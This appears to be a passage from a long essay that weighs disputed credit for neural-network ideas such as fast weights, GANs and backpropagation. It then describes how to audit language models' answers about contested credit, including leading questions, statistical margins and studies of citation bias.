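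Their argument is easy to check. In today's terms, the slow network turns each item in the sequence into two lists of numbers: a key k, which acts as a label, and a value v, which is the content to remember. It stores them by adding to a table of weights W:

W_t = W_(t−1) + v_t k_t^T

The term v_t k_t^T is an outer product, a table that contains every entry of v_t multiplied by every entry of k_t. To look something up, the system multiplies the table by a query q:

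y_t = W_t q_t

If the memory starts empty, W_t is the sum of all the outer products so far. Putting that sum into the second equation gives

y_t = Σ_(i≤t) v_i (k_i^T q_t).

The part in brackets is a single number, which is larger when the key and the query point in the same direction. The output is therefore a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. This is exactly unnormalised linear attention, which is linear because each weight is proportional to the match, and unnormalised because the weights don't have to add up to one.

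The standard transformer of 2017 uses softmax attention:

y_t = Σ_(i≤t) v_i · exp(k_i^T q_t / √d) / Σ_(j≤t) exp(k_j^T q_t / √d),

where d is the length of a key. The exponential exaggerates differences between matches, so the best match can dominate. The division makes the weights add up to one.

Suppose the memory contains three keys, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with the values 10, 20 and 30. The query (1, 0) is identical to the first key, so the ideal answer is 10.

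- The fast-weight memory returns 10 + 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 28, because the third key overlaps with the query.
- Dividing by the total weight of 1.6 brings the answer to 17.5.
- Softmax attention, with the query scaled up to (10, 0) and the √d left out for simplicity, gives the first value about 98 per cent of the weight and returns 10.4. (A trained model can learn to make its queries longer.)

Softmax attention needs more memory and computation to achieve this precision. A fast-weight system needs only one table of fixed size, however long the text is. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains that a transformer has to keep every key and value, so its memory grows in proportion to the text's length. The total amount of computation grows with the square of the length. But with keys of length d, the fixed table can hold at most d key-value pairs without any of them interfering.

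Schlag and colleagues therefore proposed a different update that first checks what the table already returns for a key and then stores only the correction. In the example, the same query would return 14.8 instead of 28.

The claim about linear transformers is mathematically sound, regardless of who wrote the proof. The biography has a "better source needed" tag, which is reasonable because Schmidhuber co-wrote the proof with two others. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier also concluded that the early 1990s work already contained the unnormalised mechanism.

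But a reader of the biography's opening could easily miss the word "linear" and think that Schmidhuber introduced the principles of transformers in general. According to akmaier, the 2017 paper made a different contribution that was also important. It combined softmax attention with several attention operations running side by side, information about word order, a training recipe, and calculations that suited the available hardware, none of which follows from the fast-weight equations.

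If matching equations were enough to earn the credit, Schmidhuber would have to share it with earlier researchers. The attention article traces attention without softmax to Karl Steinbuch's Lernmatrix of 1961 and Teuvo Kohonen's correlation matrix memory of 1972, and the term "fast weights" to about 1981. Schmidhuber added a network that learns by gradient descent (repeated small corrections that reduce the error) which keys and values to write. That contribution is real but narrower than "principles of linear transformers" suggests.

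Whether his work influenced the transformer is a separate question. The transformer's documented origins are in machine translation. In 2014, translation systems compressed each sentence into one list of numbers, which lost detail in long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues added attention so that the system could look back at individual words. In 2016, Jakob Uszkoreit and others used attention without the step-by-step processing of earlier networks. Uszkoreit suspected that attention alone would be enough for translation, and he co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper with seven others.

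That paper cites LSTM but not Schmidhuber's 1992 paper. Someone on the team may still have read the 1992 paper or picked up its ideas from lectures or conversation, but there seems to be no evidence that it influenced them.

After 2021, the corrected update became the basis of a family of efficient models, including DeltaNet. The attention article describes a recent variant, Kimi Delta Attention. Schmidhuber's early work has a better-documented connection to these models than to the original transformer.

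Credit for the word "attention" is also disputed. In Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?*, Schmidhuber claims to have used it first, in his 1992 paper. Psychologists had been studying selective attention since the 1950s, so he can only mean the word's use for this kind of network. Bahdanau was more modest about his own part, admitting that he had not foreseen attention as the core operation of a network. But he said that when he saw the transformer paper, he told his labmates that the older recurrent networks were dead.

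### Artificial curiosity and adversarial networks

Schmidhuber's 1991 paper was about how to make a machine explore. One network, the controller, produces outputs x, such as actions. The environment reacts with y(x), and a second network, the model, tries to predict the reaction. If M(x) is its prediction, the game is roughly

max over the controller, min over the model, of the average of (M(x) − y(x))².

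The model is trained to make its prediction errors small. The controller gets a reward for finding outputs that the model predicts badly, which steers it toward whatever the model hasn't learned yet. Once the model can predict something, the controller no longer gets a reward for it, which is why the paper's title mentions boredom as well as curiosity.

In the 2014 game, a generator G turns random noise z into an example, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an example is real:

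min over G, max over D, of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

E means an average, the first over real examples and the second over the generator's fakes. The discriminator is trained to give real examples high scores and fakes low scores, while the generator is trained to make fakes that score high.

In a 2020 article in the journal *Neural Networks*, Schmidhuber argued that generative adversarial networks are a special case of artificial curiosity. In this special case, the environment's reaction is 1 if the controller's output belongs to a given set, such as a collection of real photographs, and 0 if it doesn't. The controller then corresponds to the generator and the model to the discriminator, and each network again tries to defeat the other. The likeness is substantial and goes beyond both papers having two networks.

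Taken literally, however, the special case wouldn't work. A generator will almost never produce an exact copy of a photograph in the collection, so the environment would almost always return 0. The model could then be right almost every time by always predicting 0, however good the fakes were, and the controller would learn nothing. The 2014 game avoids this by also training the discriminator on real photographs, which are covered by the first average in the formula.

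The addition looks small, but it makes imitation the goal of the game, whereas the 1991 game doesn't aim to imitate anything. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, if neither network has any limits on what it can represent, the generator does best by matching the distribution of the real examples exactly. The discriminator can then only guess, and it gives every example a score of one half.

The 2014 paper does discuss earlier work by Schmidhuber, but a different piece of it. In predictability minimisation, another method from the early 1990s, one network tries to predict each unit of a second network from the other units, and those units learn to be unpredictable. Goodfellow and colleagues listed three differences. In their method:

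- the competition is the whole of the training, whereas in predictability minimisation it only supports some other task;
- one network passes a rich output, such as a picture, to the other, whereas in predictability minimisation the networks compete over a single number;
- the training is a minimax game (each side tries to minimise what the other tries to maximise), whereas predictability minimisation is an ordinary optimisation problem.

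Schmidhuber disputes the last of these and maintains that predictability minimisation is also a minimax game. According to the paper, Goodfellow's team knew about some of his adversarial work and thought theirs was different. The paper's discussion of earlier work doesn't mention the 1991 curiosity paper, so it doesn't support the words "based on" in the deep learning article.

Noise-contrastive estimation is a better candidate for influence in the GAN article. It trains a model to tell data from random noise, it uses the same loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) as GANs, and Goodfellow studied it during his doctorate. But the article calls it "another inspiration", which implies that the ideas listed before it were also inspirations. Those include a 2010 blog post by Olli Niemitalo, who never implemented the idea, and a 2013 method for modelling animal behaviour. The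 article doesn't connect either of them to Goodfellow.

### Rosenblatt, Ivakhnenko and the first deep network

Schmidhuber sometimes argues for crediting other people. Others have called him the "father of deep learning", but he gives that title to Ivakhnenko, a Soviet scientist. Ivakhnenko and Lapa's 1965 method builds a network one layer at a time. Each unit fits a simple polynomial to the outputs of the layer before it, and the method then uses separate data to discard units that don't help. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers.

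The argument for Rosenblatt is that he got there earlier, with something he thought of as a neural network. His multilayer perceptron of 1958 had a hidden layer whose weights were random and never changed. In his 1962 book he described four-layer versions in which the last two layers had learned weights, and he used the phrase "back-propagating errors". Someone who prefers Rosenblatt can also fairly point out that Ivakhnenko and Lapa described their own method as a form of polynomial regression, or as a generalisation of his perceptron.

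The reply is that Rosenblatt's learning procedure for the deeper layers didn't work well. He had the phrase about propagating errors backwards but no effective way to do it. The deep learning article says his procedure "was not a functional one" and credits Ivakhnenko and Lapa with the first *working* algorithm. The word "working" matters a great deal here, as "practical" did for the silt wheel. An auditor would want an independent history that explains what Rosenblatt's four-layer machines could and couldn't learn. The history article doesn't settle this, because one section describes two learned layers and another describes a learning rule that could train only one.

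Rosenblatt's book credits another candidate, R. D. Joseph, with a 1960 network that was equivalent to a variation of the four-layer design. The deep learning article then asks whether Joseph should count as the originator, which is odd in an encyclopedia, where editors are supposed to report such arguments instead of starting them. In 1967 Amari published the first multilayer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, now the dominant approach. Rina Dechter introduced the term "deep learning" to machine learning in 1986.

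### Schmidhuber's case and LeCun's objection

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, for their work on deep neural networks. Schmidhuber had complained in a 2015 article that the three "heavily cite each other" but "fail to credit the pioneers of the field".

He has a good case on backpropagation. Both the deep learning article and the history article trace the method to Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis, and Werbos was the first to apply it to neural networks, in 1982. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous with a 1986 paper that, according to the deep learning article, didn't cite the original work. "Popularised" is the right word for what their paper did, and that was a considerable achievement, since almost nobody was using the method.

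Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns across a whole image, have a similar history. Kunihiko Fukushima designed the basic layers around 1980. Alex Waibel's speech network of 1987 shared weights in a similar way and trained them with backpropagation, and Wei Zhang used the combination to recognise letters in 1988. LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, and several banks later used its successor to read cheques. Saying only that LeCun invented convolutional networks would leave out most of these contributions.

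Some of the credit Schmidhuber's own group claims is also well founded. DanNet, which Dan Cireșan and colleagues built at IDSIA, won an image-recognition contest in August 2011 with better-than-human results, and the group's networks won four more competitions by September 2012. AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, won the much larger ImageNet competition that October. DanNet came first, but people usually credit AlexNet with starting the boom that followed.

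The record is less clear for very deep networks. Schmidhuber's group published the highway network in May 2015, and a team at Microsoft published the residual network (ResNet) that December. Both let information bypass some layers, which makes a very deep network easier to train. The biography describes ResNet as a variant of the highway network, while the history article says the two teams worked "concurrently". The publication dates can't show which account is right, because a team may have worked on an idea for months before publishing it.

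LeCun made the best-known objection to Schmidhuber in a 2016 statement to The New York Times. He called Schmidhuber "manically obsessed with recognition" and wrote that he "keeps claiming credit he doesn't deserve for many, many things". LeCun also complained that Schmidhuber would stand up at the end of talks to claim credit for what the speaker had just presented. Researchers jokingly call this being "schmidhubered".

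Schmidhuber replied that LeCun had not provided "a single example", and then published a long list of his disputes with all three prize-winners. He has a point, because LeCun's statement is mostly about Schmidhuber's character, and an auditor can't check that the way they could check an equation. Some in the field also think that people undervalue Schmidhuber's work because his manner irritates them.

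His *Annotated history* is more useful as evidence. It has at least 666 references, many to researchers who have no connection with him, and in it he acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest. A work like this is an excellent guide to old papers that others have overlooked, but a poor sole source for how much those papers mattered, especially his own.

### What is known about the edits

Schmidhuber's Wikipedia biography carries a notice that a major contributor appears to have a close connection with him. Like other maintenance notices, it records an editor's suspicion. The contributor could be Schmidhuber, a former student, someone at one of his institutions, or someone with no connection to him.

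In a forum post, one Wikipedia editor alleges that Schmidhuber or his fans repeatedly added a phrase about spotlights of attention to the transformer article to make his early work sound closer to modern attention. The editor reports removing it each time and dismisses the name "linear transformers" for fast weights as a play on words.

This is weak evidence about who made the edits. The editor openly hates Schmidhuber, took one side in the edit war, and gives no account names or links to edits. The allegation relies on recognising a style, in particular a habit of crediting obscure originators over famous ones. Anyone convinced by Schmidhuber's history might write the same way. The complaint about a play on words is also wrong about linear attention, since the equations are the same. It would be fair if someone had dropped the word "linear".

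The same editor also says that they rewrote the article on Ivakhnenko's method with the full mathematics, so that readers could judge whether it was deep learning, and that someone undid the whole rewrite a few months later. The text that the editor objects to presents the method as a synthesis of several sciences and brings in Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It does read like promotion of Ivakhnenko, but there is no sign that Schmidhuber had anything to do with it.

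The passage that recurs in four articles is also inconclusive. A single advocate could have added it to all of them, but Wikipedia's editors routinely copy text from one article to another. The revision histories would show whether the same account added all four copies and wrote much of the biography, but not who was using the account.

In 2026 the history section of the transformer article did not include the disputed phrase or mention fast weights, so the removals seem to have lasted. Omitting fast weights may be slightly unfair to Schmidhuber, since a sentence describing them as a forerunner of linear transformers would be accurate and easy to source. But editors could reasonably decide that it belongs in the attention article, where the point already appears.

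### Verdicts

| Disputed credit | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: Schmidhuber or Bahdanau | Different kinds of credit | Schmidhuber published a learned form of linear attention; Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention to neural translation, which led to the transformer |
| Fast weights influenced the 2017 transformer | Unresolved | The mathematics is related, but there is no known evidence of influence |
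| GANs: Schmidhuber or Goodfellow | Different kinds of credit | Schmidhuber published an earlier game between networks; Goodfellow and colleagues designed the one that learns to imitate data |
| GANs are "based on" artificial curiosity | Unresolved | The 2014 paper discusses a different method by Schmidhuber |
| First deep network: Rosenblatt or Ivakhnenko | Different kinds of credit | Rosenblatt described learning in two layers first; Ivakhnenko and Lapa had a method that could train many |
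| Backpropagation: Linnainmaa or Hinton and his co-authors | Different kinds of credit | Linnainmaa published the method; Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it popular |
| Convolutional networks: Fukushima or LeCun | Different kinds of credit | Fukushima designed the layers; LeCun and colleagues trained a network that read real handwriting |
| Hopfield "republished" Amari's network | Unresolved | Someone independent would have to compare the two models |
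| ResNet is a variant of the highway network | Unresolved | The designs are related, but publication dates don't show whether one team drew on the other |
| Werbos described backpropagation in his 1974 thesis | Contradiction | The deep learning article and the history article can't both be right |

The dispute over Werbos should be the easiest to settle, because a 1994 book reprints his thesis. An editor who knows the mathematics could read the thesis, check whether it contains the algorithm, and correct whichever article is wrong.

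## Measuring what a model says about contested credit

Verdicts like those on neural-network methods can serve as an answer key for testing a language model. The auditor chooses a set of disputes, writes the key from independent sources, and then asks the model about each dispute many times, in neutral and leading wordings, in several languages, and with search on and off. The auditor should finalize the list of disputes and the key before asking any questions, because seeing the answers creates a temptation to drop an awkward dispute or adjust a verdict.

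### Choosing disputes and writing the key

The closest published work to an audit of this kind is Guey and colleagues' study of 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. They fixed their selection rule in advance. A dispute qualified if it fitted the question "Who invented it?", the claimants came from at least two countries, and a peer-reviewed source documented the rival claims. This rule excluded disputes between compatriots, which an audit of promotional editing should include because co-founders who fall out often come from the same country.

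The audit also needs comparison cases. Some should be inventions with no serious dispute over credit, to check whether the model makes up a dispute. Others should be real disputes where nobody has found promotional editing on the relevant pages.

The key should be based on sources that the claimants and their associates didn't write, excluding Wikipedia and anything that cites it. If specialists agree, the key contains a single credit claim. If they disagree, the auditor records each position that an independent specialist has defended in print, the kind of credit it concerns, and any positions that the evidence rules out. Two people should do this separately and compare their results.

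Each answer gets three yes-or-no scores: whether it states the dispute, names the parties, and matches the kind of credit in the question. (If the question only says "invented", a match means explaining what each person did.) Take the fictional silt wheel again, which Brandl was the first to build and Marlow the first to sell. Suppose historians accept both facts but disagree about which of the two to call the inventor. The model's answers to "Who invented the silt wheel?" might score as follows:

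| Answer | States the dispute | Names both parties | Matches the kind of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Edith Marlow invented it." | No | No | No |
| "Marlow is often regarded as the inventor, though credit for inventions is complicated." | No | No | No |
| "Historians disagree about whether Brandl or Marlow built the first one." | No | Yes | No |
| "Brandl built the first one and Marlow was the first to sell them. Historians disagree about which of them to call the inventor." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

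The answer that calls credit "complicated" sounds more balanced than the flat statement above it, but it tells the reader nothing more about who else was involved. *DELPHI* (2023), an older test of chatbots on controversial subjects, scored acknowledging a controversy separately from covering the opposing views. It treated the stock phrase "As an AI language model" as a sign of acknowledgement, though the phrase gives no information about the controversy. Guey and colleagues were stricter. They counted an answer that hedged but named no rival as erasure, their term for presenting one claimant as settled fact and leaving out the others.

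The answer about who built the first silt wheel has the opposite fault, because it presents the credit as disputed when the evidence settles it. Guey and colleagues couldn't detect this fault because their scale ran from erasure to "contested" and they included no undisputed inventions.

A question about a specific act needs its own answer key. "Marlow" is a complete answer to "Who first sold silt wheels?", and mentioning a dispute would only confuse the reader.

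Language models can do much of the scoring. In the study of inventions, two models agreed on 98.4 per cent of decisions about whether an answer named a given claimant, but on only 79.1 per cent of answers when they also had to judge how open the dispute seemed. No human coders checked either result, so an auditor should have people score a sample.

### Wording the questions

A question can favor one side without the writer noticing. *MillStone* (2025) used a model to restate debate questions, such as "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?", as topics with two opposing positions. A question about credit can similarly name both candidates, as in "Who invented the silt wheel, Brandl or Marlow?", with the order of the names reversed half the time.

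Naming both claimants makes the question fair but gives the model part of the answer. In the study of inventions, 11.2 per cent of answers to open questions left out every rival, compared with 3.1 per cent when the question named two claimants. An auditor who asks only two-name questions will see fewer omissions than ordinary users do.

Other omissions appear only when the question isn't directly about credit. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on quotations. GPT-5.1, for example, correctly named Alice Walker when asked who wrote a quotation, but left her out when asked to summarize the context in which it was written. The researchers call this suppression, and found it widespread even when the author's name was in the model's input.

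A user can lead the model by stating an opinion ("I've always thought Marlow invented it"), asking for confirmation ("Marlow invented it, right?") or assuming the claim in another question ("Why did Marlow have such trouble patenting her invention?"). The last kind is easy to forget. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test of six commercial chatbots on news questions. Many scored above 90 per cent on multiple-choice questions, but reliability fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong. Each leading question should also have a matching version that favours the other claimant.

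A sensible minimum is to ask the questions in each claimant's language and in one language not tied to any claimant. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) used a similar design for 251 disputed territories, with questions in the languages of the claimant countries and English as a control.

Search can change a model's answer even when the documents it finds are largely neutral. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) tested GPT-4o on the Spratly Islands, which six countries dispute. When asked in Chinese without documents, GPT-4o assigned the islands to China. In two of the retrieval settings, it switched to Vietnam despite largely neutral documents. Asking for citations also changed some answers, so a test that compares answers with and without search should ask for sources in both conditions or in neither.

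Anyone testing a model should ask each question several times, each in a fresh conversation, and record the model's version and the date. They should also check that the answers are complete. In the study of inventions, GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, finished only about 23 per cent of its answers until the researchers switched off its reasoning. That solved the problem, but users who leave reasoning on may get different answers.

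### Four measures

- **Share of credit.** For each party, this is the share of answers that credit them. The shares can add up to more than 100 per cent, since an answer can credit several people.
- **Dispute rate.** This is the share of answers that state the dispute recorded in the key. For undisputed inventions, the auditor counts how often the model claims there is a dispute.
- **Stability.** The auditor takes the most common answer to each wording, then calculates the share of wordings that agree with the most common result overall.
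- **Yielding.** For party A, this is P(A alone | question leads towards A) − P(A alone | neutral question). The auditor calculates the same for party B and averages the two.

Suppose a model credits Marlow alone in 40 per cent of neutral answers and 70 per cent of answers to questions that lead towards her. The figures for Brandl are 30 and 40 per cent. Yielding is the mean of the two increases, (30 + 10) / 2, or 20 points. The separate increases are also worth reporting, because this model is much easier to push towards Marlow than towards Brandl.

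Yielding depends heavily on the neutral question. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models to confirm personal choices, such as calling a cat Luna. On average, the effect of "right?" on agreement was:

- −7 points when the neutral question was "Is Luna the better choice?"
- −1 point when the user had also mentioned the alternative, Willow
- −17 points when the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?"

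Depending on the baseline, the tag can appear to have almost no effect on the same models or to make them agree much less often. The form of pressure also matters. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often than at baseline when the user added "right?", but 14 points more often when the user added "maybe?". Saying "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average.

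Cat names have no correct answer, so these figures don't carry over to questions about inventors. But an auditor who used only "right?" could easily conclude that newer models resist leading questions in general. Small template details also matter. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that moving the answer-format instruction changed how often models gave way, regardless of the wording.

It also helps to calculate yielding separately for disputes where the model's neutral answers are stable. If those answers vary with the wording, a change after a leading question may have little to do with the pressure. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies a similar filter, counting only questions that a model answers correctly with the options in either order.

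### How many questions are enough

Suppose 140 of 200 answers credit only the more famous claimant. If the answers were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.064,

or about 6 points either side of 70 per cent.

But if the 200 answers come from 20 disputes with ten wordings each, they are not independent. A model that credits Marlow in one wording will probably credit her in the others. The margin then grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of wordings per dispute and ρ is the correlation between answers within a dispute. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is √5.5, or about 2.3, and the margin is about 15 points, the same as for about 36 independent answers.

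More disputes help much more than more wordings:

| Disputes | Wordings of each | Answers | Margin (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 14.9 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 14.3 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 11.0 points |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 7.8 points |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that uses the data instead:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄).

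SE₀ is the standard error for independent answers, s_i is the score of answer i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different answers to the same dispute. This correction tripled the standard error on a real reading test and nearly doubled it on maths questions that came in several languages, a structure much like that of a multilingual credit audit.

With only 20 disputes, even 15 points is probably a little too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual confidence intervals fail on small clustered samples and recommends a Bayesian model that includes the clusters. Another option is to resample whole disputes instead of single answers, as the library *evalci* (2026) does. Such corrections can change conclusions. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political framing, the large effects survived a correction of this kind but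 several small ones did not.

Repeating questions has limits too. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, asking each question four times halves the variance, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. To compare two models, or the same model with search on and off, the auditor should calculate the difference for each dispute and then average the results, because this cancels out much of the variation between disputes.

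### What a test of inventors found

Guey and colleagues collected 75,896 usable answers in June 2026 from eleven models: GPT-5.3 Chat, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3, Mistral Small, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Seed 2.0 Lite, Qwen3.6 Plus, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM-5.1. Of these answers, 4.6 per cent left out all rivals, and 60.5 per cent presented credit as fully contested.

The 4.6 per cent figure makes the models look better than they would in ordinary use, because about four-fifths of the questions named two claimants. The 11.2 per cent figure for open questions is closer to what most users would see.

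The mix of questions also affects the comparison between disputes. Erasure was most common for insulin, at 23.6 per cent, followed by the liquid-fuel rocket (16.2) and the airplane (10.0). It was rare for radio (0.8). But the number of questions per dispute implies that a third of the insulin questions were open and only one in fifteen of the radio questions, so the rate on the open radio question could be as high as 12 per cent. Calculus had the same mix as insulin and no erasure, so the disputes do differ, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

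The language of the question made a clear difference for some claimants:

| Claimant | Named when asked in their associated language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov (radio) | 85% in Russian | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | 98% in Chinese | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (airplane) | 81% in Portuguese | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci (telephone) | 89% in Italian | 83% |
| Nicolae Paulescu (insulin) | 68% in Romanian | 69% |
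| The Wright brothers (airplane) | 99% in English | 98% |

Overall, asking in a claimant's associated language raised the odds of naming them by 80 per cent (95 per cent interval: 33 to 143 per cent). This is an average gain of about 6 percentage points. The smaller gains in the table, such as Meucci's 6 points, are hard to interpret because the main claimants for magnetic resonance imaging also gained 2 to 4 points in English. That case was meant as a control, since English is the associated language of all of them. Popov's gain of 37 points is far larger than the gains in the control.

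Grok 4.3 erased rivals in 11.5 per cent of answers and Qwen3.6 Plus in 10.3 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for GLM-5.1. The researchers attributed part of this difference to terse models naming fewer people. Brevity can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.3 Chat gave some of the shortest answers and erased rivals in only 3.2 per cent of them.

This study directly tested how models handle contested credit, but it measured only whom a model names, not whether the model credits them correctly. An answer that wrongly called Marlow the first builder and mentioned Brandl only as a rival would have counted as acknowledging the dispute. The study also didn't include leading questions. No published test seems to cover disputed company founders or the neural-network disputes, or to compare models' answers about credit before and after documented promotional editing.

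Models' answers about other disputed history also vary with language. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) reports that Hungarian answers to one statement about demography had an agreement score of only 0.38 with the consensus across models and languages, while answers about the Romanian Holocaust agreed almost perfectly across all languages.

### Whose papers models cite

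Much more research has looked at which papers models cite, a rough measure of credit in science. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the details of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest references from its weights alone. About 43 per cent of the suggestions matched a real publication. About 90 per cent of those were among the most-cited tenth of their field and year, and over 60 per cent were in the top 1 per cent, more than twice the share in the papers' real reference lists.

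GPT-4o's references had more citations even when the researchers compared them with an equal number of the most-cited references from each real list. They made this comparison because a model may be more likely to reproduce a famous title accurately, in which case discarding the failures would leave mostly famous papers.

Newer models show the same bias. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers on language processing, removed sentences containing citations, and asked six models to fill the gaps. The models' choices had between 1.3 and 4.5 times as many citations as the human authors' choices, with GPT-5.1 at 3.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 4.5. The comparison is a little unfair because the models were given only the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on either side of the gap, while the human authors knew the whole paper.

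For disputes over credit, it may matter more that human authors used 19 per cent of their citations to disagree with a work or contrast it with their own, while the models did so in only 11 to 17 per cent. When the original sentence was critical, the models replaced it with an endorsement 12.5 to 31.1 per cent of the time. A history of an invention written this way would probably play down objections to the accepted story.

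The concentration doesn't depend on visible signs of fame. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic panels of 30 real papers, drawn from 120 on a single topic. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the years, and hid the venues and citation counts. Each model could cite at most ten papers per panel. The most-cited tenth of papers received 23 to 30 per cent of all citations, against 15.6 per cent for random choice. Eight experts showed no comparable preference, though one of them completed most of the task.

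The study doesn't rule out that the models recognised some papers from their titles. Either way, the eleven models largely favoured the same papers, which limits the value of the common check of asking several models and trusting what they agree on. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found that a reference was real 95.6 per cent of the time if at least three of ten models cited it. Agreement is a good filter for fabricated references, but models that share preferences could easily agree on the wrong inventor.

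### Separating promotion from fame and from Wikipedia

A model may favour a claimant simply because they are famous. To separate fame from promotion, the auditor needs to compare claimants with equally famous people whose pages nobody promoted. In a similar test on quotations, Berman and colleagues used counts of Google results to match authors of different race and gender. White authors, particularly men, still got more correct attributions. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) uses a cleaner method for systems that search. It leaves a paper's content unchanged and varies only the signs of authority attached to it.

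Matching on present-day fame can hide the effect the auditor is looking for. If edits to Marlow's biography led newspapers to repeat her version, she will have more search results today because of those edits. Matching her with someone who now has the same number would remove part of the edits' effect from the comparison. The auditor should match on fame from before the edits began, measured, for example, from newspaper archives.

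Agreement with Wikipedia is also weak evidence that Wikipedia caused an answer, because Wikipedia's editors and the model draw on many of the same books and articles. Suppose a model agrees with Wikipedia on 18 of 20 disputes, and independent histories agree with both on 17 of those 18. In the other three disputes, Wikipedia differs from the histories, and the model matches Wikipedia in one and the histories in two. Only these three disputes help show which source influenced the model, and they slightly favour the histories.

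A distinctive error is more informative. If a wrong date first appeared in a Wikipedia article and the model repeats it, Wikipedia is probably the original source, though the model may have learned the date from one of the many sites that copy Wikipedia.

Guey and colleagues tested whether the advantage of a claimant's own language disappeared after controlling for the size of the claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question. It barely changed, with the odds ratio falling from 1.59 to 1.50. But an article's length doesn't determine how much credit it gives the claimant, so the test doesn't measure the effect of the article's wording. For closed-book answers, measuring that effect requires evidence from the training itself, such as training-data attribution, which estimates which documents most affected an answer.

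## How training turns conflicting pages into an answer

A developer's copy of Wikipedia might contain one article that credits Edith Marlow with the first silt wheel and another that credits Josef Brandl. Pretraining has no step that determines which article is right. The name a user later sees depends on how often each version appears, how it is worded, and which training texts the question resembles.

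### Fitting the mixture

The example of Wikipedia's founders, where a 70/30 split in the texts led to probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, follows a general rule. Suppose a share q of the training texts continue a certain sentence with "Marlow" and the rest with "Brandl". If the model gives "Marlow" a probability of p, its average loss at that point is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The slope of L is zero where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is true only when p = q, regardless of who actually built the wheel. Giving one name all the probability would be worse, because the loss would be infinite the first time the other name appeared.

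The fit also depends on context. Suppose 36 of 40 local-history pages credit Marlow, but only 6 of 60 engineering pages do, so that 42 per cent of all the pages credit her. A model that can tell the two kinds of page apart will give her a probability of 90 per cent in text that reads like local history and 10 per cent in text that reads like engineering. Two users who phrase the question differently may then get different names. *Language Model Behavior*, a 2023 survey of research on earlier models, described factual recall as highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The same mechanism could explain why models in Guey and colleagues' test named Popov much more often in Russian, though nobody has counted how often Russian training texts credit him.

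The answer also depends on a setting called temperature, T, which controls how randomly the system chooses its words. The system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If Marlow has a probability of 40 per cent and Brandl 60, Marlow appears in 40 per cent of answers at T = 1, in 31 per cent at T = 0.5, and in almost none as T approaches zero. At a very low temperature, an edit that raised Marlow's probability from 40 to 45 per cent would have no visible effect, but one that raised it from 48 to 52 would change nearly every answer.

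Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied what such a conflict does inside a model. They wrote Wikipedia-style biographies of fictional people. A thousand people had two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as the person's university, and another thousand had only one biography. They continued training four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters (weights) on these texts, and trained a second copy of each without the contradictory biographies.

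They then read off each model's top prediction after every layer. In GPT-2 XL, both copies' confidence rose steadily through the first 40 of 48 layers. In the last eight, it rose almost to certainty in the copy trained without contradictions and fell in the other. All four models showed this pattern. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits store the competing facts, so the second biography doesn't simply overwrite the first.

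The researchers could flip a model's answer by copying the output of one layer from the model without contradictions. The best layer worked in 21 to 67 per cent of cases on the fictional biographies, but in only 14 to 43 per cent on real-world facts. The real-world facts came from *DYNAMICQA* (2024), a test set that includes facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Models are more uncertain about its disputed facts than about its settled ones.

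### Errors that agree with each other

One might hope that training favours the truth anyway, because true statements agree with one another while errors scatter. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models trained from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The main measure was the correct solution's share of the probability, counting every wrong solution that the error-making program could have written:

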